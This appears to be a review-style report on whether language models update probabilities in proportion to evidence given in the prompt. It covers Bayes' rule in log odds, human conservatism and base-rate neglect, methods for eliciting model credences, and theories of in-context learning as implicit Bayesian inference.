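# Bayesian Belief Updating by Language Models from Evidence in the Prompt

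## What updating in proportion to evidence means and how it is measured

Bayesian updating means using Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It answers by continuing a prompt, the text that a user or a program supplies. The prompt can include evidence, such as a run of coin flips, a witness's report, or a laboratory result. This evidence shifts the model's answers without changing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Machine-learning researchers call this in-context learning, and a growing number of experiments test whether the shift has the direction and size that Bayes' rule prescribes.

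Whether a model updates in proportion to evidence matters wherever people or programs act on its probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by automated research, where a model's output can determine which hypothesis to pursue and which experiment to run. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since the 1960s, and most of the measures now used with language models come from their work.

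### Bayes' rule in odds and in log odds

Suppose one machine part in a hundred has a crack. A scanner flags 90% of cracked parts and 10% of sound ones, and it has just flagged a part. How likely is that part to be cracked?

The prior is the probability before the evidence, here 1%. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 90/10 = 9. Bayes' rule is at its simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p):

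posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that a part has a crack are 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a posterior probability of 8.3%. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 parts, 10 have cracks, and the scanner flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 sound parts, so 9 of the 108 flagged parts, or 8.3%, have cracks.

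Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The last term is the weight of evidence, the change in log odds that a piece of evidence produces. Igoe and colleagues report it in decibans; 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten. The scanner's flag is worth 9.5 decibans whatever the prior was. If a second and a third scanner of the same quality also flag the part, and their errors are independent, each adds another 9.5, and the three flags raise the probability from 1% to 8.3%, then to 45%, then to 88%. Nearly all the measurements below use log odds because these three steps are equal on that scale, though they differ in percentage points.

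Bayes' rule also constrains whole sequences of credences through exchangeability and the martingale property. Exchangeability means that reordering the observations leaves their joint probability unchanged. The martingale property means that the expected future credence equals the present one.

### Two coefficients for two kinds of error

In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a compact description of how people depart from the rule. It puts a multiplier on each term:

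log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

A Bayesian gives the prior and the evidence full weight (a = b = 1). When b is below 1, the credence moves less than the evidence warrants, which is called conservatism; when b is above 1, it moves more, which is called overreaction. Base-rate neglect is a below 1, where the base rate is how common something is in the population and serves as the prior. Someone who ignores the base rate (a = 0) takes the scanner's 9 to 1 as the final odds and arrives at 90%. Someone who gives the evidence half its weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the prior odds by 3 instead of 9 and arrives at 2.9%.

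Papers use different letters for the two coefficients. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a long review of the human experiments, writes c for the evidence coefficient and d for the prior coefficient. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, write β for evidence and α for the prior, and use the rule to make language models imitate decision-makers with a chosen bias. They also describe an alternative form of conservatism, which takes a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior probabilities. Under that form, updating halfway from 1% to 8.3% gives 4.7%, which corresponds to b = 0.72 on Grether's scale, not 0.5.

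A single posterior is not enough to determine both the weight on the prior (a) and the weight on the evidence (b). In the scanner problem, an answer of 90% fits ignoring the base rate and reading the scanner correctly (a = 0, b = 1), but it also fits using the base rate correctly and greatly overweighting the scanner result (a = 1, b = 3.09). Similarly, an answer of 2.9% fits either underweighting the evidence (a = 1, b = 0.5) or overweighting the prior (a = 1.24, b = 1). Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, makes this point about the literature on human judgment, where too small a movement away from the prior does not by itself show whether people overweight the prior or underweight the evidence.

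Changing the problem separates the candidates. The table gives the answer that each pair of coefficients produces in three versions of the scanner problem.

| Coefficients | Prior 1%, likelihood ratio 9 | Prior 50%, likelihood ratio 9 | Prior 1%, likelihood ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (Bayesian) | 8.3% | 90% | 1% |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| a = 1, b = 3.09 | 90% | 99.9% | 1% |
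| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 2.9% | 75% | 1% |
| a = 1.24, b = 1 | 2.9% | 90% | 0.3% |

When the prior is 50%, the log prior odds are zero, so b is the only coefficient that affects the answer. When the likelihood ratio is 1, its log is zero, so only a affects the answer. An experiment that varies both the prior and the likelihood ratio can estimate both coefficients by regression.

Early psychologists often skipped this step. Benjamin recounts that they usually used the "accuracy ratio", a person's log posterior odds divided by the correct log posterior odds. When the priors are unequal, this ratio mixes the two coefficients. The person who halves the evidence in the scanner problem has an accuracy ratio of 1.46, which misleadingly suggests that they updated too much.

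### What people do

Ward Edwards and his student Lawrence Phillips pioneered the standard experiment. The experimenter shows participants two bags of poker chips with known mixtures of colours, picks one at random, draws chips from it and asks how probable it is that they came from the mostly red bag. In Edwards's example, one bag is 70% red and the other 70% blue, and the draw is eight red chips and four blue. Most people's intuitive answer is 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Since the priors are equal, b accounts for the whole gap, and its value is between 0.25 and 0.41.

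Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three such experiments and found that participants usually updated less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. The shortfall did not depend on the prior or the amount of data, but it was smaller when each datum was less diagnostic. Half a century later, Benjamin pooled 16 papers on problems of this type. With equal priors, the average b was 0.20 overall and 0.38 in the experiments that paid participants for accuracy. For a single chip, it was 0.70. Unlike Phillips and Edwards, Benjamin found that the amount of data mattered, with lower values of b for larger samples.

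This seems to happen partly because people look at the wrong feature of the sample. In a symmetric problem, the correct answer depends only on the difference between the two counts, so 2 out of 2 and 51 out of 100 are equally strong evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people samples from one of two card decks. Two thirds of the cards were marked one way in one deck, and one third in the other. For samples of 4 to 2, 8 to 4 and 40 to 20, the correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. People had apparently responded to the proportion, which was the same in all three samples. Later experiments found a milder version of this error, in which people took some account of sample size but too little.

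Kahneman and Tversky's better-known work concerns the prior. In 1973 they gave two groups the same personality sketch of a man called Jack and asked how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketch came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that it came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The sketch's likelihood ratio is unknown, but it is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's. The result should be the ratio of the two groups' prior odds, which is 5.4. Across this sketch and four similar ones, the groups' mean answers were 55% and 50%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.2 and puts a at roughly 0.12. Participants given no sketch answered with the base rate. When the sketch was designed to carry no information, the median answer in both groups was 50%, though later attempts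 to replicate this finding have had mixed results.

The cab problem gives people all the numbers they need to calculate the answer. In a city where 15% of the cabs are Green and 85% are Blue, a witness who gets the colour right 80% of the time says the cab in an accident was Green. The probability that it was Green is 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel put the question to high-school graduates, about 10% of them came close to that. The most common answer, given by 36%, was 80%, which is the witness's reliability and ignores the base rate. Complete neglect like this is extreme, and in most studies base rates have some effect. Wording also matters a good deal, because far fewer people neglect base rates when the problem gives the colours of cabs involved in accidents instead of the colours of cabs in the city.

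For a while, psychologists thought the two lines of work contradicted each other, because one found that people updated too little and the other found that they jumped to conclusions. Benjamin argues that the findings are compatible because a and b can both be below 1, as they are in his pooled data. In that data, a is 0.60 overall and 0.43 in the paid experiments. In experiments where evidence arrives piece by piece, the weighted averages are 0.88 for a and 0.53 for b.

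These averages can be applied to the scanner problem only as an illustration, because Benjamin stresses that the coefficients vary with the problem and are descriptions, not constants of human nature. With a = 0.60 and b = 0.20, the answer is 9.0%, which is almost exactly right because two large errors cancel. With a = 0.43 and b = 0.38, the averages from the paid experiments, it is 24%, which is far too high even though the evidence still gets less than half the weight it should.

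Benjamin therefore thinks researchers should ask when people update too much and when they update too little, not which they do in general. People mostly update too little, but he lists three exceptions. They overreact when the two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions, as with one urn at 60% red and another at 50%. They may overreact to evidence that agrees with what they already think. And base-rate neglect makes them update too much when the prior is extreme and the evidence points the other way, as in the scanner example and most famous demonstrations. A study that tests language models only in this last situation will find that they update too much, while one that uses only balanced urns could well find that the same models update too little.

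### Reading a credence from a language model

People in these experiments write down a number. Experimenters can get a number from a language model in several ways, which measure slightly different things. This report uses "credence" for the probability a model assigns to a claim, however the experimenter measures it.

The direct way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability. In *BASIL*, a study of models that defer to their users' opinions, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) did this in three ways: they asked for a percentage, asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true, and asked for the percentage repeatedly with some randomness in the output. Stated probabilities work with any model, including those whose internal numbers are not public, but they are coarse. Igoe and colleagues collected about 13,000 stated probabilities from each of their models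 and found fewer than 100 distinct values per model. Near 0 and 1, such coarse answers can cause serious errors on a log-odds scale. In the scanner problem, a model that starts from 1% has a b of 1.09 if it rounds the correct 8.3% up to 10%, and 0.75 if it rounds down to 5%. An answer of 0% or 100% has no finite log odds.

In a related distortion, people give less extreme answers when they report probabilities than when they report odds. Benjamin warns that a reluctance to name extreme numbers can be mistaken for either conservatism or base-rate neglect. This reluctance cannot fully explain people's answers, because they differ between problems with the same correct answer. Anyone testing a model can run the same check by comparing its answers to such problems.

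The second method uses the probabilities a model assigns to tokens instead of a number the model writes. A model's output layer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an experimenter with access to that layer can compare the probabilities of two tokens. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows the model a record of coin flips, asks for the next outcome as H or T, and compares the probabilities of H and T as the first token of the reply. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the poker-chip design to language models, using multiple-choice questions and reading the probabilities of the option letters. Because models tend to favour some positions in a list, it asks each question several times and rotates the options through the positions so that the preference cancels out. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*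 (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) scores whole phrases by combining the probabilities of their tokens, for example "William Shakespeare" against "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is".

Token probabilities have fine resolution, but it is less clear what they represent. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a good forecaster asked to predict the next flip will say heads every time. A model that does the same has a token probability near 100% for heads, and scoring that as a credence would misclassify a sensible choice as an overreaction.

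The remaining method in common use is frequency over samples, which means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it, the frequency approaches the token probability when the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the output distribution, is 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log odds between two such answers, and so doubles both a and b without changing how the model handles the evidence. If the model reasons in text first, the frequency averages over many lines of reasoning, while a token probability read after one of them reflects only that one. Small probabilities also require many samples. With 100 answers, the estimate of an 8.3% probability has a standard error of nearly three percentage points.

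Some researchers study the network's internal states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the distributions that LLMs write down with the distributions that a simple linear model recovers from those states.

A model may be nearly certain to write "70%" when asked for a probability, yet give "yes" a token probability of 95% on the same question, and neither reading is necessarily a malfunction. Atwell and colleagues chose stated percentages partly because earlier work had found them better calibrated than token probabilities, meaning closer to the actual frequencies. Samanta and colleagues delivered the same coin flips either all in one prompt or one per turn, and the smaller models' credences followed visibly different paths. In work on human learning, Shavit shows mathematically, though not yet experimentally, that a forced choice between two outcomes after the same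 cue carries no information about whether the learner has corrected for how common the cue is, whereas a graded rating does.

Many of these papers call the measured probabilities "beliefs." Atwell and colleagues use the word as economists do, to mean little more than a probability estimate. They treat the elicited probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and do not assume that they correspond to any state inside the model. This usage does assume that the probabilities can be judged by the standards of probability theory, so that a change in them can be too large. It leaves open whether the model believes anything and whether the probabilities would guide its behavior in another setting. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether the token probabilities they measure track the beliefs relevant to action.

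### Two standards of correctness

A model's update can be judged against an external reference, which is the correct posterior given a prior and likelihoods that the experimenter has fixed, as with the urns. This comparison can show that a model is wrong, in which direction and by how much. But exact likelihoods exist for artificial cases such as chips, coins and simulated users, and for very few of the questions people really ask. The prompt must also convey everything the reference takes into account. In one task from Samanta and colleagues, the model has to infer a film viewer's type from a series of ratings. The prompt gives each type's average rating of each film, but the reference uses the full distributions of ratings. Samanta and colleagues therefore treat the reference as an upper bound and expect some gap between it and the model's performance.

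A self-consistency reference is computed from the model's own probabilities. Atwell and colleagues ask the model separately for the prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and the posterior. They then use Bayes' rule to compute what the posterior should have been from the other three. This requires no ground truth, so the method can be used on questions without a known correct answer, such as whether an action was immoral. Imran and colleagues do the equivalent in log odds, using token probabilities read in separate contexts.

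This kind of reference tests only coherence. A model that puts the prior for a cracked part at 1%, and the scanner's flag rates at 90% for cracked parts and 10% for sound ones, is coherent if it gives a flagged part an 8.3% chance of being cracked. But if the scanner actually flags 99% of cracked parts and 1% of sound ones, the correct answer is 50%. A failure is also ambiguous, because the error may lie in the update or in the likelihoods the model gave when the experimenter asked for them out of context. The distinction between the two references is not always sharp. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* describes its measure as one of self-consistency but takes the likelihoods from the model that plays the opponent, and these may differ from the observing player's own.

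Imran and colleagues' main measure is the correlation between the updates a model made and those it should have made by its own likelihoods. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that halved the weight of every piece of evidence would still score 1. The slope measures the size of the updates, but papers define it in opposite ways. Imran and colleagues fit the observed update to the expected one, so a slope below 1 means underreaction, as with b. Igoe and colleagues, whose hypotheses have known outcomes, measure how far the true odds change per unit of the model's update, so a slope below 1 means overreaction. A model that doubled the weight of every piece of evidence would have a slope of 2 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. The notation can also confuse readers, because Cheng and colleagues use β for the evidence coefficient and Igoe and colleagues use it for the outcome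 slope.

The two slopes are also not simply reciprocals. Random scatter in a model's updates lowers the outcome slope but doesn't change b, the slope of observed on expected updates. Scatter in the likelihoods read from a model lowers b. A noisy but unbiased model can therefore seem to overreact when measured by the outcome slope and seem conservative when measured by b.

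## The theory that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference

Several groups of researchers argue that language models learn Bayesian updating as a by-product of learning to predict text, even though they aren't explicitly trained to combine priors and likelihoods. They reason that the best way to predict a text is to infer from its beginning what kind of text it is. If they are right, models should normally give the prior and the evidence their full weight (a = b = 1), and departures from this need explaining.

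### Documents with a hidden concept

The best-known version of the theory comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their running example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word, although OpenAI never explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples.

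The theory assumes that each training document is generated from a hidden concept θ, which is drawn from a prior p(θ) and determines how the words follow one another. The concept might be "short biography", in which a name tends to lead to a nationality, and the nationality to an occupation. Formally, the concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token from each state it visits. The training text as a whole is a mixture of these processes, one per concept. Predicting the next tokens well from the previous tokens alone requires inferring the concept.

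A prompt in this setting consists of n examples and a test input. Each example has an input ("Albert Einstein was") and an output ("German"), a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next, and all the examples come from the same concept, θ*. Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly. Its prediction is then the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation averaged over hypotheses by their posterior probabilities:

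p(output | prompt) = Σ over θ of p(output | prompt, θ) × p(θ | prompt)

If concepts vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. Every concept contributes to the prediction, so the model doesn't have to pick one. Learning the task from the examples means that the weight moves onto θ*.

### Why the weight moves to the right concept

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of a rival concept θ against the right one are

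p(θ | prompt) / p(θ* | prompt) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] × [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

The last factor is a likelihood ratio. Xie and colleagues write it as exp(n × r), where r is the log likelihood ratio per example. If r converges to a negative number as n grows, the factor shrinks to zero, and so does the rival's weight in the average, however strongly the prior favoured it.

The reason r should be negative is easiest to see when the examples are independent given the concept. The log likelihood ratio of the whole prompt is then a sum with one term per example, and the average of these terms approaches the expected value of a single term. That expected value is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of θ from θ*, which is the average log probability lost per example by predicting with θ instead of θ*. The divergence is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so each example then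 adds, on average, a fixed weight of evidence against the rival θ.

Real prompts don't satisfy the independence assumption. In a biography, "German" leads to "physicist" and not to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the list of examples is improbable text under every concept, including the right one. The hidden state also carries over from one example to the next, which makes the examples dependent. The argument survives because only the ratio matters: a jump that is equally improbable under all concepts cancels out. The mismatch does harm only where concepts differ in how improbable they make the jump. Xie and colleagues bound that harm with two error terms per example, and their distinguishability condition requires that for every rival θ

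(KL divergence of θ from θ*, summed over the tokens of one example) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

The delimiter term vanishes if the delimiter is equally probable under all concepts and in all states, and it grows if, for example, line breaks are much more common in one kind of document than in another. The start term accounts for each example beginning afresh, in a hidden state where a document of that kind might rarely begin. It equals log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability of any starting state under θ*. With ten hidden states, c cannot exceed 1/10, so the start term alone is at least 10 decibans, which makes the condition demanding. It is only a sufficient condition, so prompts that don't meet it may still work.

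To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose that a typical example is 15 times as probable under the right concept as under its only rival, and that the mismatch can reduce this ratio by at most a factor of ten. The odds in favour of the right concept then grow by a factor of at least 1.5 per example, on average. At that minimum rate, a concept that starts at 1% reaches 37% after ten examples and 97% after twenty. If the mismatch could reduce the ratio by a factor of twenty, there would be no guarantee that the odds grow, even with a thousand examples. Longer examples help because the KL divergence adds up over tokens, while the maximum effect of the mismatch is the same for each example. Since the tokens of the inputs contribute to this sum, their wording is evidence about the task, along with the pairing of inputs and outputs.

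If some rivals are too similar to θ* to satisfy the condition, they also make similar predictions, so mistaking one of them for θ* adds little error. Under some further assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that the excess error then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) derives the same kind of average over a hidden variable, with an error that falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

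Xie and colleagues' main theorem applies only in the limit of infinitely many examples, and it guarantees that the model's most probable output is correct, but not that its probabilities are. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly, which makes Bayes' rule a premise rather than a finding. The theorem shows that a perfect predictor of the training text would learn tasks from prompts despite their odd format, but whether a trained network comes close to a perfect predictor is an empirical question.

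### A synthetic language with five concepts

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset called GINC from five concepts, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. They trained both transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Both learned from prompts, and their accuracy rose with the number of examples (up to 64) and the length of each example, as the theory implies.

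The control experiments are more informative than the main result. When the training text came from a single concept, more examples did not help. In-context learning also failed when the training text had random transitions, so that the network saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no consistent concepts. It failed again on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training text. All three failures are what one would expect from a network that uses examples to choose among concepts it already knows, and the last shows that in-context learning can be limited to those concepts.

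Other results fit the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 long examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy, a 16-layer one 85%, and an LSTM 96%. Only the LSTM's lead exceeds the margin of error. Yet the two transformers had the same loss on held-out text from the training distribution (1.33), and the LSTM's was slightly worse (1.35). A network's loss on such text therefore does not determine how well it learns from a prompt. This makes sense because the loss is an average over typical text, and prompts are so improbable that it hardly constrains what a network does with them.

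Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the order of the same four examples. The order of independent evidence should not matter under Bayes' rule, but neighbouring examples are dependent under a hidden Markov model, so even an exact Bayesian with this prior could be somewhat sensitive to order. Order effects therefore clearly violate Bayes' rule only when the data are exchangeable under the prior the model is supposed to have.

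### Why log loss rewards the posterior predictive

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that the link between prediction and Bayes' rule holds for tasks of any kind, not only for hidden Markov models. The proof uses log loss, the quantity that language-model training minimises, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. In the paper's procedure, a program draws a task from a prior, generates a dataset D from the task, and hides the label y of one data point x. The network receives D and x and outputs a probability distribution q for y, and its loss is −log q(y).

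Consider all the occasions on which the network sees the same D and x. The tasks behind them differ, and they occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities given D. The hidden label therefore follows the posterior predictive p(y | x, D), and the expected loss is

expected loss = entropy of p + KL divergence of q from p

The network cannot change the entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains even for the best predictor. It can reduce only the KL divergence, which is zero when q equals the posterior predictive.

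A box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. A coin drawn at random lands heads once. The posterior probability that it is the heads-heavy kind is 80%, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A predictor that assigns 68% to heads on the next flip has an expected log loss of 0.627 (with natural logarithms). One that assumes the coin is heads-heavy and assigns 80% has a loss of 0.667, and one that ignores the first flip and assigns 50% has a loss of 0.693. Overreaction and conservatism both increase the loss, so training can push a network towards 68% even if the training data never identify which coin was drawn.

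This is a strong argument, but it requires that the network can represent the posterior predictive and that training finds it. The expectation also covers only datasets drawn from the prior. As with the GINC prompts, evidence that is very improbable under the prior contributes almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to make the network handle it correctly.

Müller and colleagues checked the argument on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth functions for which the exact answer is known. The transformer's means and confidence intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with more training datasets. When they also treated the prior's settings as unknown, which leaves no exact formula, the transformer came closer to the true posterior predictive than the two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster. Their transformer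 receives no information about the position of each data point, so the order of the data cannot affect its predictions. Language models do receive position information, because they need it to read sentences.

*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that when a model learns the posterior predictive directly, training on many tasks determines the balance between prior and likelihood, and the user has no way to adjust it. In Grether's terms, a and b result from training, and nobody sets them.

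### Small transformers trained for the purpose

Researchers can test how closely transformers approximate Bayesian inference by training small ones on artificial tasks whose correct posteriors can be computed. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, used prompts that list inputs x with the values f(x) of an unknown function. In their cleanest experiment, f was a linear function of ten variables, and its coefficients came from one of two clusters. The first coefficient was centred at +3 in one cluster and −3 in the other. The correct prediction is a weighted average of the best predictions for the two clusters, and the weight shifts towards the right cluster as the prompt provides more examples.

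The transformer's errors followed the exact Bayesian curve at almost every point. Panwar and colleagues also calculated the coefficients implied by the network's predictions and found them nearly identical to the Bayesian ones. They take this as evidence against the common idea that a model first recognises the task and then solves it, since recognising and solving the task are a single step in the Bayesian average. Shuffling the examples did not change the network's performance on ordinary linear regression.

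A second experiment, by Panwar and colleagues, found that a transformer's bias towards smooth or wiggly curves is a prior learned from its training data. They trained networks on sums of waves. When every frequency was equally common in training, the network showed no bias. When low frequencies were more common, it showed a bias towards them after two or three examples, which faded as it saw more. When high frequencies were more common, the bias was towards those instead.

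These networks were trained on squared error, so their target was the posterior mean. A network can match that mean without having the right uncertainty. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests the uncertainty by comparing the entropy of a network's predictions with the entropy of the exact posterior at each step.

In one task, the prompt reveals a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols, pair by pair. After ten pairs, the correct prediction for a new symbol gives equal probability to each of the ten unused outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such mappings, too many for a network to memorise, yet a transformer with 2.7 million parameters was off by only 0.003 bits on average. This accuracy is impressive, but the task involves no weighing of evidence, since each pair only rules out the mappings that contradict it.

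Another task does require weighing evidence. The prompt gives the transition and emission probabilities of a newly drawn hidden Markov model with five states, followed by a series of its outputs, and the network has to track the probability of each state. At each step, the correct procedure is to move the current probabilities forward through the transitions and then multiply them by the likelihood of the new output. The average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, and rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. This gradual rise suggests that the network had learned a procedure it could keep applying rather than a table of answers for 20 steps. With attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions) disabled in the top two layers, a network did nearly as well at 20 steps, but its error at 50 steps was 1.79 bits, out of a maximum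 of 2.32 for five outcomes.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared architectures, and here their numbers call for some caution.

| Network | Mapping task, error in bits | Hidden-state task, error in bits | Recall of a stored pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

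(Mamba is a recurrent design whose memory updates depend on the input; a feedforward network has neither memory nor attention.) The transformer's error on the hidden-state task is about 650 times the 0.000075 in Agarwal and colleagues' main result, even though the two transformers have almost the same number of parameters. They explain that they optimised one for the task and matched the other to the rival architectures. Since two transformers can differ by a factor of 650, a twofold difference between Mamba and the transformer means little. The LSTM's failure is larger, which is odd because LSTMs beat transformers on GINC, whose text also came from hidden Markov models. A likely reason is that GINC has five fixed concepts, which a network can store in its weights, whereas here the network has to read a new model from the prompt and apply it.

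So transformers of modest size can update almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, including when the prompt supplies the likelihoods. But the experimenters trained these networks on one kind of task and scored them using the same prior as in training. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to ruling out hypotheses and tracking hidden states, and do not extend it to Bayesian model comparison in general.

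### Bayesian with respect to which prior?

Training data are a finite sample, so they don't settle which prior a network should learn. Suppose a network trains on draws from just two urns, one 30% red and one 60% red, picked at random from all possible urns. It is then given three draws from an urn, all red. If its prior gives equal weight to the two training urns and none to any others, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the 60% urn, and the probability that the next ball is red is 57%. If its prior treats every possible proportion as equally likely, the probability is 80%. Both are correct applications of Bayes' rule to the same evidence, but an experimenter who has the second prior in mind would call a network with the first prior conservative.

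In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this ambiguity experimentally. They trained networks on linear functions of eight inputs with noisy outputs, and varied the number of different functions in the training set. If the function in the prompt comes from the training set, the optimal prediction averages the predictions of the training functions, with more weight on those that fit the prompt better. If it is a new function drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as the training functions, the optimal prediction comes from ridge regression, which fits a linear function while keeping its coefficients small.

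With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only those functions, doing very well on them and badly on new ones. With more training functions, they moved away from that predictor and towards ridge regression. They then solved new tasks much better than that predictor would, but their training loss was above the minimum. More data per function moved the networks towards the known functions below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, and towards ridge regression above it. At 32,768 functions, the standard training run includes each function nearly 4,000 times, so too little exposure to memorise the functions doesn't explain the shift towards ridge regression.

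Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning. That seems right, and it contradicts the premise of Xie and colleagues' theorem that the model matches its training distribution exactly. But the word "non-Bayesian" in their title overstates the result. As they say, ridge regression is the Bayesian answer under a Gaussian prior. The networks used the evidence well, under a broader prior than their training tasks supplied.

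In the same regression problem, Panwar and colleagues found a clue to why training would produce a prior that makes the training loss worse. With 128 to 2,048 training functions, their networks first learned to handle new functions as well as ridge regression does. With further training, they lost this ability and moved towards the training functions.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both findings by applying Bayes' rule to the choice between two predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the tasks in the training set, while the general predictor considers the whole distribution behind them. They treat training as a process that weighs the two against each other. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, because it has to store every task. Its complexity lowers its prior log-odds,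 and its better fit is evidence that builds up during training. With few tasks, memorising adds little complexity, so the memorising predictor is favoured early in training. With more tasks, the general predictor is favoured at first and the memorising predictor later. With enough tasks, the general predictor is favoured throughout training. This would also explain why larger networks, which can memorise more easily, needed more tasks to reach the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' results.

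The model has three free parameters, and it closely predicted the transformers' outputs, even under training conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit those parameters. It held for urns, linear regression and classification. It also yielded the new prediction that the time before a network starts memorising grows superlinearly with the number of tasks. It is a convincing reply to Raventós and colleagues for small networks, but it drops part of the original theory. In the intermediate range, the network's output is a blend of two Bayesian predictors. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior to use would shift the blend as the prompt provided evidence. If training fixes the blend instead, the network is not exactly Bayesian under any single prior.

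One danger of this defence is that someone who can choose the prior after seeing the results can call almost any pattern of predictions Bayesian. Researchers can avoid this by testing properties that hold for every prior. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem that if a series of predictions is exchangeable, a hidden variable with a proper prior and likelihood underlies it, even if nobody designed one. The martingale property is a weaker requirement that also holds for every prior, and language models violated it in earlier tests on synthetic data.

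### From next tokens to an assistant's answers

For a deployed model, the theory implies that evidence in the prompt should shift token probabilities about as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, given a prior that reflects the training text. The match should be closest for text similar to the training text, and it should improve as examples accumulate. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds a model of large language models on this basis and extends it to activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) are more guarded in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They report, from a review of earlier work, that transformers trained to do Bayesian inference approximate it, whereas general-purpose language models give evidence a weight that depends on its position.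 Coin-flip experiments test the prediction directly, because the correct posterior for a coin is easy to compute.

In this theory, the model's prior is over documents. When a prompt says that 1% of parts are cracked, that sentence is further evidence about what text comes next, not a replacement for the prior. The most likely continuation of a document may not be the correct answer to the question in it. A model that perfectly predicted how the high-school graduates answered Bar-Hillel's cab problem would give their most common answer, the mistaken 80%, a token probability of 36%. It would be an ideal Bayesian in predicting the text, even when the answer it produced neglected the base rate. How often this happens in practice depends on how often the training text solves such problems correctly and how clearly the prompt indicates a competent author.

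Post-training takes models further from the theory, because the log-loss argument does not cover training to follow instructions, please raters or reach verifiable answers. The argument also does not cover probabilities that the assistant writes down. It concerns the distribution over the next token, while a stated "70%" is a sequence of tokens drawn from that distribution. A model could update its token probabilities perfectly when it continues a series of coin flips and still be unable to state the result reliably in words. Panwar and colleagues found that small networks came very close to the Bayesian answer, but they leave open how strongly the Bayesian view holds for real language models.

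## Estimating the bias of a coin from its flips

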